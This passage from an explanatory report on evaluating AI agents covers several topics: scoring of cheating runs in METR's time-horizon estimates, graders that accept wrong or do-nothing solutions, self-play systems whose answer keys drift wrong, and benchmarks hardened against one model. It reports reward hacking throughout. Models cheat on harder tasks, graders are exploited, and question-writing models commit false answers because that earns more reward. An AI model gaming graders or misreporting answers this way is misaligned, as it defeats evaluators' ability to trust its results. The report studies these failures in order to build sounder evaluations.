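Leaving out the cheating runs removes most of the hard games and raises the score well above 50 per cent. Roth and colleagues' main measure of ability is the win rate in games without cheating, so it is inflated in the same way whenever models cheat more on harder games. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives the closest estimate here, though it is slightly too low because the model would have won about 8 of those games honestly.

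METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

METR didn't consider these estimates robust, and it had said in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The two higher figures are therefore poor estimates of what the model can do, but they show that a scoring decision can change the result more than moving from one generation of models to the next.

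### How lenient official graders are

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks, in which 22 per cent had exploitable graders. The models used in the audit were told to look for exploits, so this figure shows how many tasks allow cheating but is little guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary runs.

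Lenient graders also pass honest mistakes. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official graders of six benchmarks, mostly with solutions they had deliberately damaged, for example by removing one step from a reference solution or changing one value. A sound grader should reject these near-misses. The table lists the defects they confirmed by running the graders.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
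|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | On 24 tasks, doing nothing satisfies the database check; on 33 others, the grader accepts a near-miss |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 106 | On 36, a reference solution with one part removed gets full marks |
| Agents' Last Exam, specialist technical work | 82 | On 27, the grader accepts a wrong solution or rejects a correct one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | On 6, the grader accepts a wrong result |
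| TB-Science 0.1, scientific computing | 39 | On 3, the grader accepts a wrong result |
| MCP-Atlas, use of tools | 500 | On 72, the model judge changes its verdict on identical input; on 47, it rejects a correct paraphrase |

The official grader caught only 53 per cent of the near-misses on average on the 33 τ²-bench tasks that accept a near-miss. Liam Cohen's task, which extends τ²-bench, doesn't share the do-nothing flaw, because its reference solution changes the database.

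Most of the confirmed defects make graders too lenient. The clearest exception is MCP-Atlas, whose judge errs in both directions. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5 per cent off, but on 100 tasks it failed answers that were 4 per cent off, and on 40 tasks it passed answers that were 6 per cent off.

Graders written by language models usually have the opposite fault of marking right answers wrong, as VerifierBench also found. On Terminal-Bench, the graders that Zhang and colleagues' system wrote rejected 97 per cent of do-nothing runs but accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. One might therefore expect a generated environment with a generated grader to understate ability, but this is less safe to assume when the generator and the solver learn from each other.

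### When the generator writes the answer key

In some training systems, one model writes questions and their answers, and a second model learns to answer them. The first model's reward depends on the second's results, so the first model is an adversarial generator that also controls the grader, like the designer in SPADE.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, studied Dr. Zero, a system of this kind for agents that answer questions by searching. The generator reads a source document and writes a question and an answer key. The solver then answers the question five times. If k of its answers match the key, the generator's reward is

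f(k) = (5 − k)/4 for k from 1 to 4, and 0 otherwise.

The reward is highest when exactly one answer matches. It is zero when none does, which is meant to discourage impossible questions.

Now suppose the answer key is wrong. If the solver always gives the true answer, it never matches the key and the generator gets no reward. If the solver makes the same mistake as the key once in five attempts, the generator gets the maximum reward. The generator is therefore rewarded for errors that the solver sometimes shares. The solver then trains on the wrong key, which makes it more likely to repeat the error on later questions from the same document. If this question were used as a test, a solver that was right 80 per cent of the time would score 20 per cent, because only its wrong answer would be marked right.

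Chen and colleagues measured how often wrong answers were marked right by having GPT-6 Astra check saved questions and answers against the source documents. They trained two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In the first of three rounds, 0.4 and 0.3 per cent of the solvers' answers matched a wrong key. By the third round, 6.1 and 8.8 per cent did, and about a quarter of the keys were wrong. Over the same period, fewer correct answers lost credit because of a wrong key. Disagreement between the solver and the key is a useful warning that the key may be wrong, but it became rarer as the two came to share errors.

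*R-Zero* (2025) uses its solver's most common answer to each question as the answer key. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to ensure self-generated data are correct in fields without a reliable way to check answers. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts the accuracy of R-Zero's keys at 79 per cent at first, falling to 63 per cent as training continued.

The questions themselves also got worse over five rounds of R-Zero. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 200 questions from each round, and the share judged invalid grew. R-Zero keeps a question if between 30 and 80 per cent of the solver's answers agree. This filter raised the invalid share, probably because a badly posed question produces scattered answers. Only 28 per cent of the questions that passed the filter in the fifth round were valid.

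*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds that R-Zero's later questions were harder mainly because they were longer, rather than because they required deeper reasoning, so a low score on them would be weak evidence of poor reasoning. A high score could simply mean that the solver's answers are consistent with each other.

### Checking the task and checking the answer

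A program can sometimes supply the true answer. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses coding tasks because running the code can check both the task and the solution. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters more to check the tasks or the answers.

In their experiments, a generator writes a short program and an input, and a solver predicts the output. A check admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward depends either on the program's true output or on how many of the solver's 16 answers agree. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every program has only one possible output.

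| Check on tasks | Basis of the solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Without the check, solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 training steps in Python, their agreement was nearly perfect and their accuracy nearly zero. Rewarding solvers for the true output didn't prevent the collapse in Python, because the generator wrote programs whose output changed from run to run and so had no single correct answer. In the artificial language, where such programs can't exist, the same reward kept accuracy near its starting level.

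Pu and colleagues conclude that checking the tasks matters more than improving the reward. This result is about training and doesn't fully carry over to testing. Solvers rewarded for agreement did well when the tasks were checked, but agreement would still be a bad way to score them on a test, because five matching wrong answers would be marked right.

Small leaks in the check were also hard to detect from test accuracy alone. When the check passed 5 per cent of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions did not fall much until the leak was much larger.

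### Formal verification

A mathematical proof is the strongest protection against accepting wrong answers. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a generator writes formal specifications, which state what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. If the proof passes, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, including inputs that no set of tests would have covered.

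This kept wrong solutions out of training. On 78 problems it hadn't trained on, the solver got 25 per cent right at the first attempt, compared with 11 per cent for a solver trained without generated problems.

Formal verification guarantees only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be incomplete. If a generator asks for a sorting program but requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and Verus would correctly accept it. Wilf and colleagues automatically discard specifications that aren't well formed, but a well-formed specification may still not describe the intended task. Verus also rejects some correct programs because it can't confirm their proofs.

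Nobody can write a complete specification for most agent tasks, including Liam Cohen's, but parts of his could be specified. A grader could require that his trip go through Chicago on the right day, that his other New York booking stay unchanged, and that his certificate not exceed the permitted amount. This grader would accept any suitable connection, unlike the current one, which compares the result with a single final database.

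### Independent graders

When an answer can't be proved correct, a tester can keep the grader separate from the solver. Using a different model as the grader isn't enough if it was trained on the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues showed this by rescoring 3,000 saved questions with solvers that had been trained differently.

| Solver that scores the questions | Agreement on a wrong answer, 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
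|---|---|---|
| The solver in training | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver trained on keys from the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A separate solver trained on keys from other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Repeating the whole training process with the third kind of solver setting the generator's reward cut agreement on wrong answers by about half, to 3.0 and 3.7 per cent. Asking the same model six more times and keeping only questions with consistent answers lowered the rates only to 5.7 and 7.2 per cent.

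A language model made these judgements, so it may share some errors with the solvers. But the new method also raised average scores on seven existing benchmarks by more than 8 percentage points for both models. Those benchmarks' answer keys didn't come from the training system, so this is good evidence that the improvement was real. Errors that every solver inherited from its original training would remain.

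Veritas makes its graders independent in a different way, by writing each one before any solutions exist and without access to the reference solution. It also instructs the grader to rely on the final state of the environment over the agent's account of it. In one banking task, another system's grader accepted a conversation about the customer's identity as proof that the agent had recorded the identity check. The Veritas grader checked the database for the record and correctly failed the run. But this independence also makes the graders strict, and they rejected many reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

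### Do-nothing and partial-solution controls

The easiest way to look for false acceptances is to give the grader work that should fail, as Terminal-Bench's developers do. In one TB-Science task, an agent has to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from sensor signals, and the environment comes with a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. One generated grader checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it passed an agent that did nothing. The Veritas grader simulated damage at three known points and rejected the placeholder.

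Testing a task with an agent that does nothing finds only the crudest faults. Such an agent got full marks on 23 of the 57 defective τ²-bench tasks, so a developer who relied on this test would have missed the other 34. The agent failed every Terminal-Bench and TB-Science task in the table of defects, but nine of those tasks accepted some other wrong result.

Testing graders with partial solutions reveals more faults, but someone has to confirm that the accepted solutions are wrong. On those two benchmarks, the official graders accepted 90 of the altered solutions that Zhang and colleagues tried. Only 15 of these violated a requirement of the task. The rest were still correct, for instance because the alteration had removed only a line that printed a message. Counting all 90 as grading errors would have given six times the confirmed number.

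The rarer honest success is, the more controls a tester needs. Suppose undeserved passes should make up no more than a tenth of all passes. If 60 per cent of attempts succeed honestly, the grader can wrongly accept up to 17 per cent of failed attempts, and a tester can show that it stays within this limit, with 95 per cent confidence, if it accepts none of 17 failed attempts. If only 2 per cent succeed honestly, the limit falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the tester needs about 1,300 failed attempts, again with none accepted. Both calculations assume that the controls resemble the failures of the model being tested. Deliberately damaged solutions may not, especially if the model's failures include attempts to cheat.

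Hard tests also make it easy to check every pass by hand. A model that scores 4 per cent on 278 tasks has passed only about 11, so a person can read the full record of each pass and see whether the agent did the work.

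## Difficulty aimed at one model

A task can be solvable, fairly graded and a real test of the intended ability, and still be hard for only one model. The fifth premise is that the difficulty isn't limited to the models used to generate the tasks. Difficulty is shared if other systems also tend to fail the tasks that the target model fails, and target-specific if they do about as well on those tasks as on any others.

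Suppose models A and B attempt 1,000 sound tasks, and each model always gets the same result on the same task.

| Tasks | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 600 | Passes | Passes |
| Hard for both | 100 | Fails | Fails |
| Hard only for A | 100 | Fails | Passes |
| Hard only for B | 200 | Passes | Fails |

If model A passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and model B passes 700, A is the better model. But if a generator keeps only the tasks that one of them fails, that model comes last. On the 200 tasks that A fails, A scores zero and B scores 50 per cent. On the 300 that B fails, B scores zero and A scores 67 per cent.

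A developer could leave A out of the comparison, since A was bound to score zero, but models related to A would still be at a disadvantage. Suppose a newer version of A passes everything A passes, plus 10 of the tasks that are hard for both A and B and 20 of those that are hard only for A. It passes 83 per cent of the original tasks, well ahead of B. On the tasks selected because A failed them, it scores 15 per cent and B scores 50 per cent.

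B passes 70 per cent of all the tasks but only 50 per cent of those that A fails, so some of the difficulty is shared. If the two models' failures were unrelated, B would pass 70 per cent of both sets.

A weakness that only model A has still matters to an airline that uses model A. But it isn't evidence that AI systems in general can't do the task, or that model A is worse than model B overall. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't show a lack of general intelligence.

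### Eighteen models as targets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of target model matters. They used four sets of test questions, two on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and two with multiple-choice questions that require common sense. They screened each set against 18 language models in turn, then tested all 18 models on every screened version.

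The AFLite algorithm screens test questions using the target model's internal representation of each one. It trains many simple classifiers on the representations of separate training questions, removes the test questions that enough of the classifiers answer correctly, and repeats the process on those that remain. A question survives if its answer is hard to predict from the target's representation.

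Much of the difficulty was shared across models, and screening against stronger targets generally produced harder tests for all of them. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair sets, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before screening. After screening against the strongest target, none scored above 45 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

However, the ranking of the models changed from one target to the next, and it changed most on the sentence-pair sets with strong targets. Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations. Screened tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or the surviving questions may be so hard that the models are mostly guessing and their order is due to chance. With the strongest targets, all the scores on those sets fell within about 10 points of each other. If 18 models are spread evenly over 10 points, neighbours are 0.6 points apart, which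 is less than the standard error of about 1.5 points for a score from 1,000 questions.

Guessing doesn't explain why models related to the target fell in the rankings. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank after screening against another version of the same pretrained model, one that had separate further training. All but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. None rose, though chance alone should have moved some up. But the scores were so close together that a drop of several places may reflect only a small loss of accuracy.

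Five people had labelled each sentence pair, and the stronger the target model, the less they agreed about the pairs that survived. Those pairs may have been difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and it isn't possible to tell which from the study. The build-up of wrong labels that Guo measured in photographs would produce the same pattern.

Phang and colleagues also examined two datasets of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds of one dataset, ANLI, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at about chance on those rounds, but a newly trained RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. Guessing would produce a score at about chance, so the lower score suggests that the questions were selected against RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues had only two target models to examine, so they drew no firm conclusion about questions written by people.

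Later work supports the finding that much of the difficulty is shared across models. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a test for models that judge agents' behaviour, used three small models to sort items into easy, medium and hard. Other models also scored lower, on average, on the harder items. This check excluded the three small models, so it can't show whether the hard items were even harder for them than for other models.

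The AppWorld tasks that Keren and colleagues generated allow a similar comparison for agents, because the hardening targeted only two of the four models tested.

| Agent | Role in hardening | Official tasks | Base tasks | Hardened tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Target | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Target | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
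| DeepSeek 3.1 | None | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

Hardening lowered the target models' scores by 32 points on average and the other two models' scores by 27. With 50 tasks run once each, a 5-point gap is well within chance, so there is no clear sign that hardening made the tasks especially difficult for the target. The generated tasks also failed to reproduce a large difference between the models. DeepSeek 3.1 was far behind the others on 24 of AppWorld's official tasks, but it was level with them on the base tasks and slightly ahead of Gemini on the hardened ones. A generated test can therefore change a ranking even when it doesn't target a particular model.

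### Edits that lower one model's score

Questions can also be made difficult for one model on purpose. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to make one model fail while others still succeeded. They used 285 questions and mainly three small open models, and ran automatic checks meant to preserve each question's meaning.

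In the first version of the experiment, the search for edits used only the target's answers. The table shows the results of changing individual words.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Target's loss | Losses of the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59% → 47% | 12 points | 5 and 6 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% → 52% | 22 points | 8 and 9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% → 53% | 16 points | 5 and 6 points |

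On average, the other models lost about 40 per cent as much as the target. Some of that shared loss may come from edits that damaged the question itself.

The second version looked for edits that made the target fail while the other models still answered correctly. When Mistral was the target, it lost 13 points, Qwen's score didn't change and Llama gained 2. When Qwen was the target, it fell to 47 per cent and Mistral fell to 51, so Qwen went from 15 points ahead of Mistral to 4 points behind. The method also worked on models from the same family. Llama 3.2's 11-billion-parameter model fell from 69 to 59 per cent, while the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 59 to 60. Rewriting whole questions with a model trained for the purpose lowered another target, Qwen2.5-7B, from 81 to 71 per cent.

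These results show that small edits can reverse a ranking. But the search for edits queried the same models whose scores it protected, so the edits might also lower the score of a model left out of the search. Testing a fourth model on the same edits would show whether they do.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the figures. Seven of the 18 results in the second version's three-model comparison come from a single subject, college chemistry, but Dubrovsky and colleagues still use each model's score on the full set as the baseline. They also report that the same kind of word edits, made without protecting other models' scores, lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 22 points in one experiment and 5 in another. No model they tested had more than 11 billion parameters, so the effect on today's leading models is unknown.

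### Gemini's fall on the TASTE tasks

Keren and colleagues used Gemini models for most of the work of building their customer-service tasks, though they didn't set out to lower Gemini's scores. The table shows how each agent's score changed from the original tasks to the generated ones. The last two columns are simple averages over the airline, shop and telecom tasks.

| Agent | Airline, Gemini 3 Flash as customer | Airline, GPT-5.2 as customer | Average loss, Gemini customer | Average loss, GPT customer |
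|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.56 | 39 points | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 → 0.21 | 0.66 → 0.36 | 29 points | 18 points |
| Qwen-32B | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.36 → 0.10 | 20 points | 13 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.34 | 17 points | 16 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 | Not tested | 10 points | – |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.48 → 0.36 | 4 points | 15 points |

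When Gemini plays the airline customer, Gemini 3 Flash drops from joint first to fourth, behind Claude, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. When GPT-5.2 plays the customer, Gemini 3 Flash stays first and GPT-5.2 drops from third to fourth. The standard error of a score on 50 tasks can be as large as 7 points, so the order of Gemini and DeepSeek is uncertain. Claude's 30-point lead over Gemini is probably not due to chance.

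The simulated customer explains part of Gemini's fall. In the airline domain, Gemini 3 Flash lost 30 points more than GPT-5.2 when Gemini played the customer, but only 2 points more when GPT-5.2 did. Both models did worse on the generated airline tasks when a copy of themselves played the customer, though GPT-5.2 did slightly better with its own copy in the other two domains. Over all three domains, Gemini 3 Flash lost 22 points more than GPT-5.2 with the Gemini customer and 15 points more with the GPT customer, so changing the customer removes about a third of the excess. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) had a similar problem. No model judged the results, but a difference in the software that fed the two models produced a large false gap between them.

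The remaining 15 points could come from the model that hardened the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro, which may write traps that Gemini models are especially likely to fall for. But Qwen, from a different developer, lost 37 points in the airline domain with the Gemini customer, so the traps don't work only on Gemini. Gemini may instead cope less well with the greater length of the generated tasks. It also had the most room to drop, because it started at or near the top in every domain.

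A solvability check by Gemini 3 Flash should have favoured Gemini, because it removed tasks that Gemini couldn't complete even with hints but kept tasks that would defeat only Claude or GPT-5.2. The check therefore can't easily explain Gemini's fall, and may have made the fall look smaller. It probably helped Gemini only a little, though, because the hints named the right tools, and a model that knows which tools to use is harder to trick.

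Keren and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how much the results depend on the models that wrote and checked the base tasks. Running every agent on both Gemini's and GPT-5.2's rewrites, with both customers, would separate the effect of the hardening model from that of the customer. Until then, the scores are good evidence that Gemini 3 Flash struggles with these customers but weak evidence that it is worse than GPT-5.2 at customer service.

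### Several targets instead of one

Phang and colleagues suggest screening against a varied group of models, and the outcome depends heavily on how the developer combines their results. In the example with A and B, keeping only the tasks that both models fail leaves 100 tasks, on which both score zero. This rule also favours broken tasks, which all models tend to fail. Keeping the tasks that at least one model fails leaves 400, on which A scores 50 per cent and B scores 25 per cent, which is the correct order. When results don't vary between runs, this second rule always preserves the order of the models in the group, because it discards only tasks that they all pass and so removes the same number of passes from each.

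But the second rule favours new models. Suppose model C fails the 100 tasks that are hard for both A and B, plus 150 of the 600 that are easy for both. C passes 75 per cent of the original tasks, which puts it between A and B. The 150 tasks that only C fails are not among the 400 kept, so C fails only 100 of those 400 and scores 75 per cent again, this time beating both A and B. A benchmark built this way can make a later model look like an improvement simply because its failures were not used to select the tasks.

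Using more targets also costs more and, as Phang and colleagues point out, doesn't solve the problem of questions that people disagree on. Cost is now a smaller obstacle. TASTE's customer-service tasks cost $725 to generate and $520 to run on all the agents, so five versions, each hardened by a different model, would cost about $6,200. A milder screen would also help, since the strongest targets distorted the rankings most. *Agent-RewardBench*, for instance, kept mainly items of medium difficulty. The drawback is that an easier test will saturate sooner.

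With several versions, a tester can check whether the ranking is stable and rely only on comparisons that come out the same way in every version. Targeting isn't necessarily the cause of an unstable ranking, because models with close scores can change order by chance. The tester should therefore generate two versions with the same hardening model. If the ranking changes as much between those two as between versions from different models, the choice of hardening model probably isn't the cause. A stable ranking can also be wrong if all the hardening models miss the same kind of difficulty.

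Leaving the target out of the ranking is easier, and Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the models used to build it. But the penalty extends to models related to the target, as with the newer version of A, and it isn't obvious how distantly related a model must be before it is safe to include. The target is also often a leading model, which readers particularly want to see ranked.

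*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese language models, describes a way to look for such effects without excluding any models. It addresses the opposite bias, a possible advantage for models used to build the test. It compared the model families used for filtering with families that weren't. It also compared models' scores on 300 questions from their own family with their scores on 300 from other families. The first comparison can't distinguish bias from a real difference in safety between families. The second avoids that problem by comparing each model with itself, but one family's questions may be harder, so it also needs outside models as a control.

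Skilled people can provide a reference point that doesn't depend on any model. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a measure that counts a question as adversarial only if a skilled person is more likely than a typical model to answer it correctly. The measure also accounts for disagreement among experts, because an ambiguous question could otherwise look adversarial. Comparing models with people would be expensive for long agent tasks and can't be used for tasks beyond human ability.

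### Models that write questions for one another

Another proposal avoids a single target by having every model write questions for the others. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models write short programs and ask one another what the programs would output. Running a program gives the correct answer, so no model has to act as judge. Each model also answers its own questions, and its instructions encourage it to write ones that it can answer and its rivals can't.

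Gould and colleagues found that weaker models could reliably rank stronger ones, which is encouraging for testing models more capable than the available question writers. They also found that models can write questions that favour themselves. These biases may cancel out in a balanced field, but not when one family of models is overrepresented. Suppose four equally able models take part, three of them from one family, and each writes ten questions that only its own family can answer. The three models from the same family each get 30 of the 40 questions right, and the fourth gets 10.

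Checking the questions is another difficulty. In *MathDuels* (2026), 19 models wrote 570 mathematics problems, and a verification system excluded 11 of them. The system relied on GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, which also had models in the contest, though the study tested the effect of this choice. In *The Token Games* (2026), each puzzle is a program that returns "true" for a correct solution, so any proposed solution is easy to check. But the format can also express problems that nobody knows how to solve, including open problems in mathematics.

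Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, propose rewarding question writers for questions that other models disagree on, instead of questions that defeat them. A writer poses a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Several other models, the solvers, each estimate the probability that the answer is yes. The writer's reward is the variance of those estimates, and each solver's reward depends on how close its estimate is to the committed answer.

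Rewarding variance among solvers' answers discourages several of the faults that a reward for failure encourages. An impossible question earns nothing if every solver answers 50 per cent, because the variance is zero. But a weakness peculiar to one model still earns two-thirds of the highest reward available from five confident solvers. If each solver answers 0 or 100 per cent and one disagrees with the other four, the variance is 0.16, compared with 0.24 for a three-to-two split. With such confident answers, the variance equals learnability, p(1−p), with p measured across models instead of across runs of one model.

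The grader is the weak point because it counts the writer's committed answer as correct even if it is false. In games where the questions were programs, writers committed to the program's real output 87 per cent of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times as much reward as honest ones. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score and was also the least honest writer. Solvers can therefore gain by predicting what a writer will claim, which is a different ability from working out the answer. The overall scores of 11 models had a correlation of 0.94 with their averages on existing benchmarks. This is limited evidence of validity because the models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any reasonable test would rank those two correctly.

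Questions that separate models also don't show which ability the models differ in. The reward doesn't require the questions to cover customer service or any other stated set of tasks, so the results rank the models without measuring what they can do.

*Environment Duels* (2026) applies the idea to whole environments, which nine models wrote for one another. As solvers, the models ranked much as they do on public indices, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the lead. But the hardest environments came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (third as a solver), Gemini 3.8 Flash (seventh) and Qwen3.8-27B (fourth). Writing hard environments and solving them therefore seem to be different abilities. A rating that combines them, such as the equally weighted one Han and colleagues use, is hard to interpret as a measure of either.

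The strongest solvers also improved their environments least after feedback. They may have relied too much on their first designs. Another possible reason is that their feedback came mostly from weaker models, whose runs expose fewer of the shortcuts a designer needs to close. If that is the reason, the problem will be worst for the leading model, since all its opponents are weaker.
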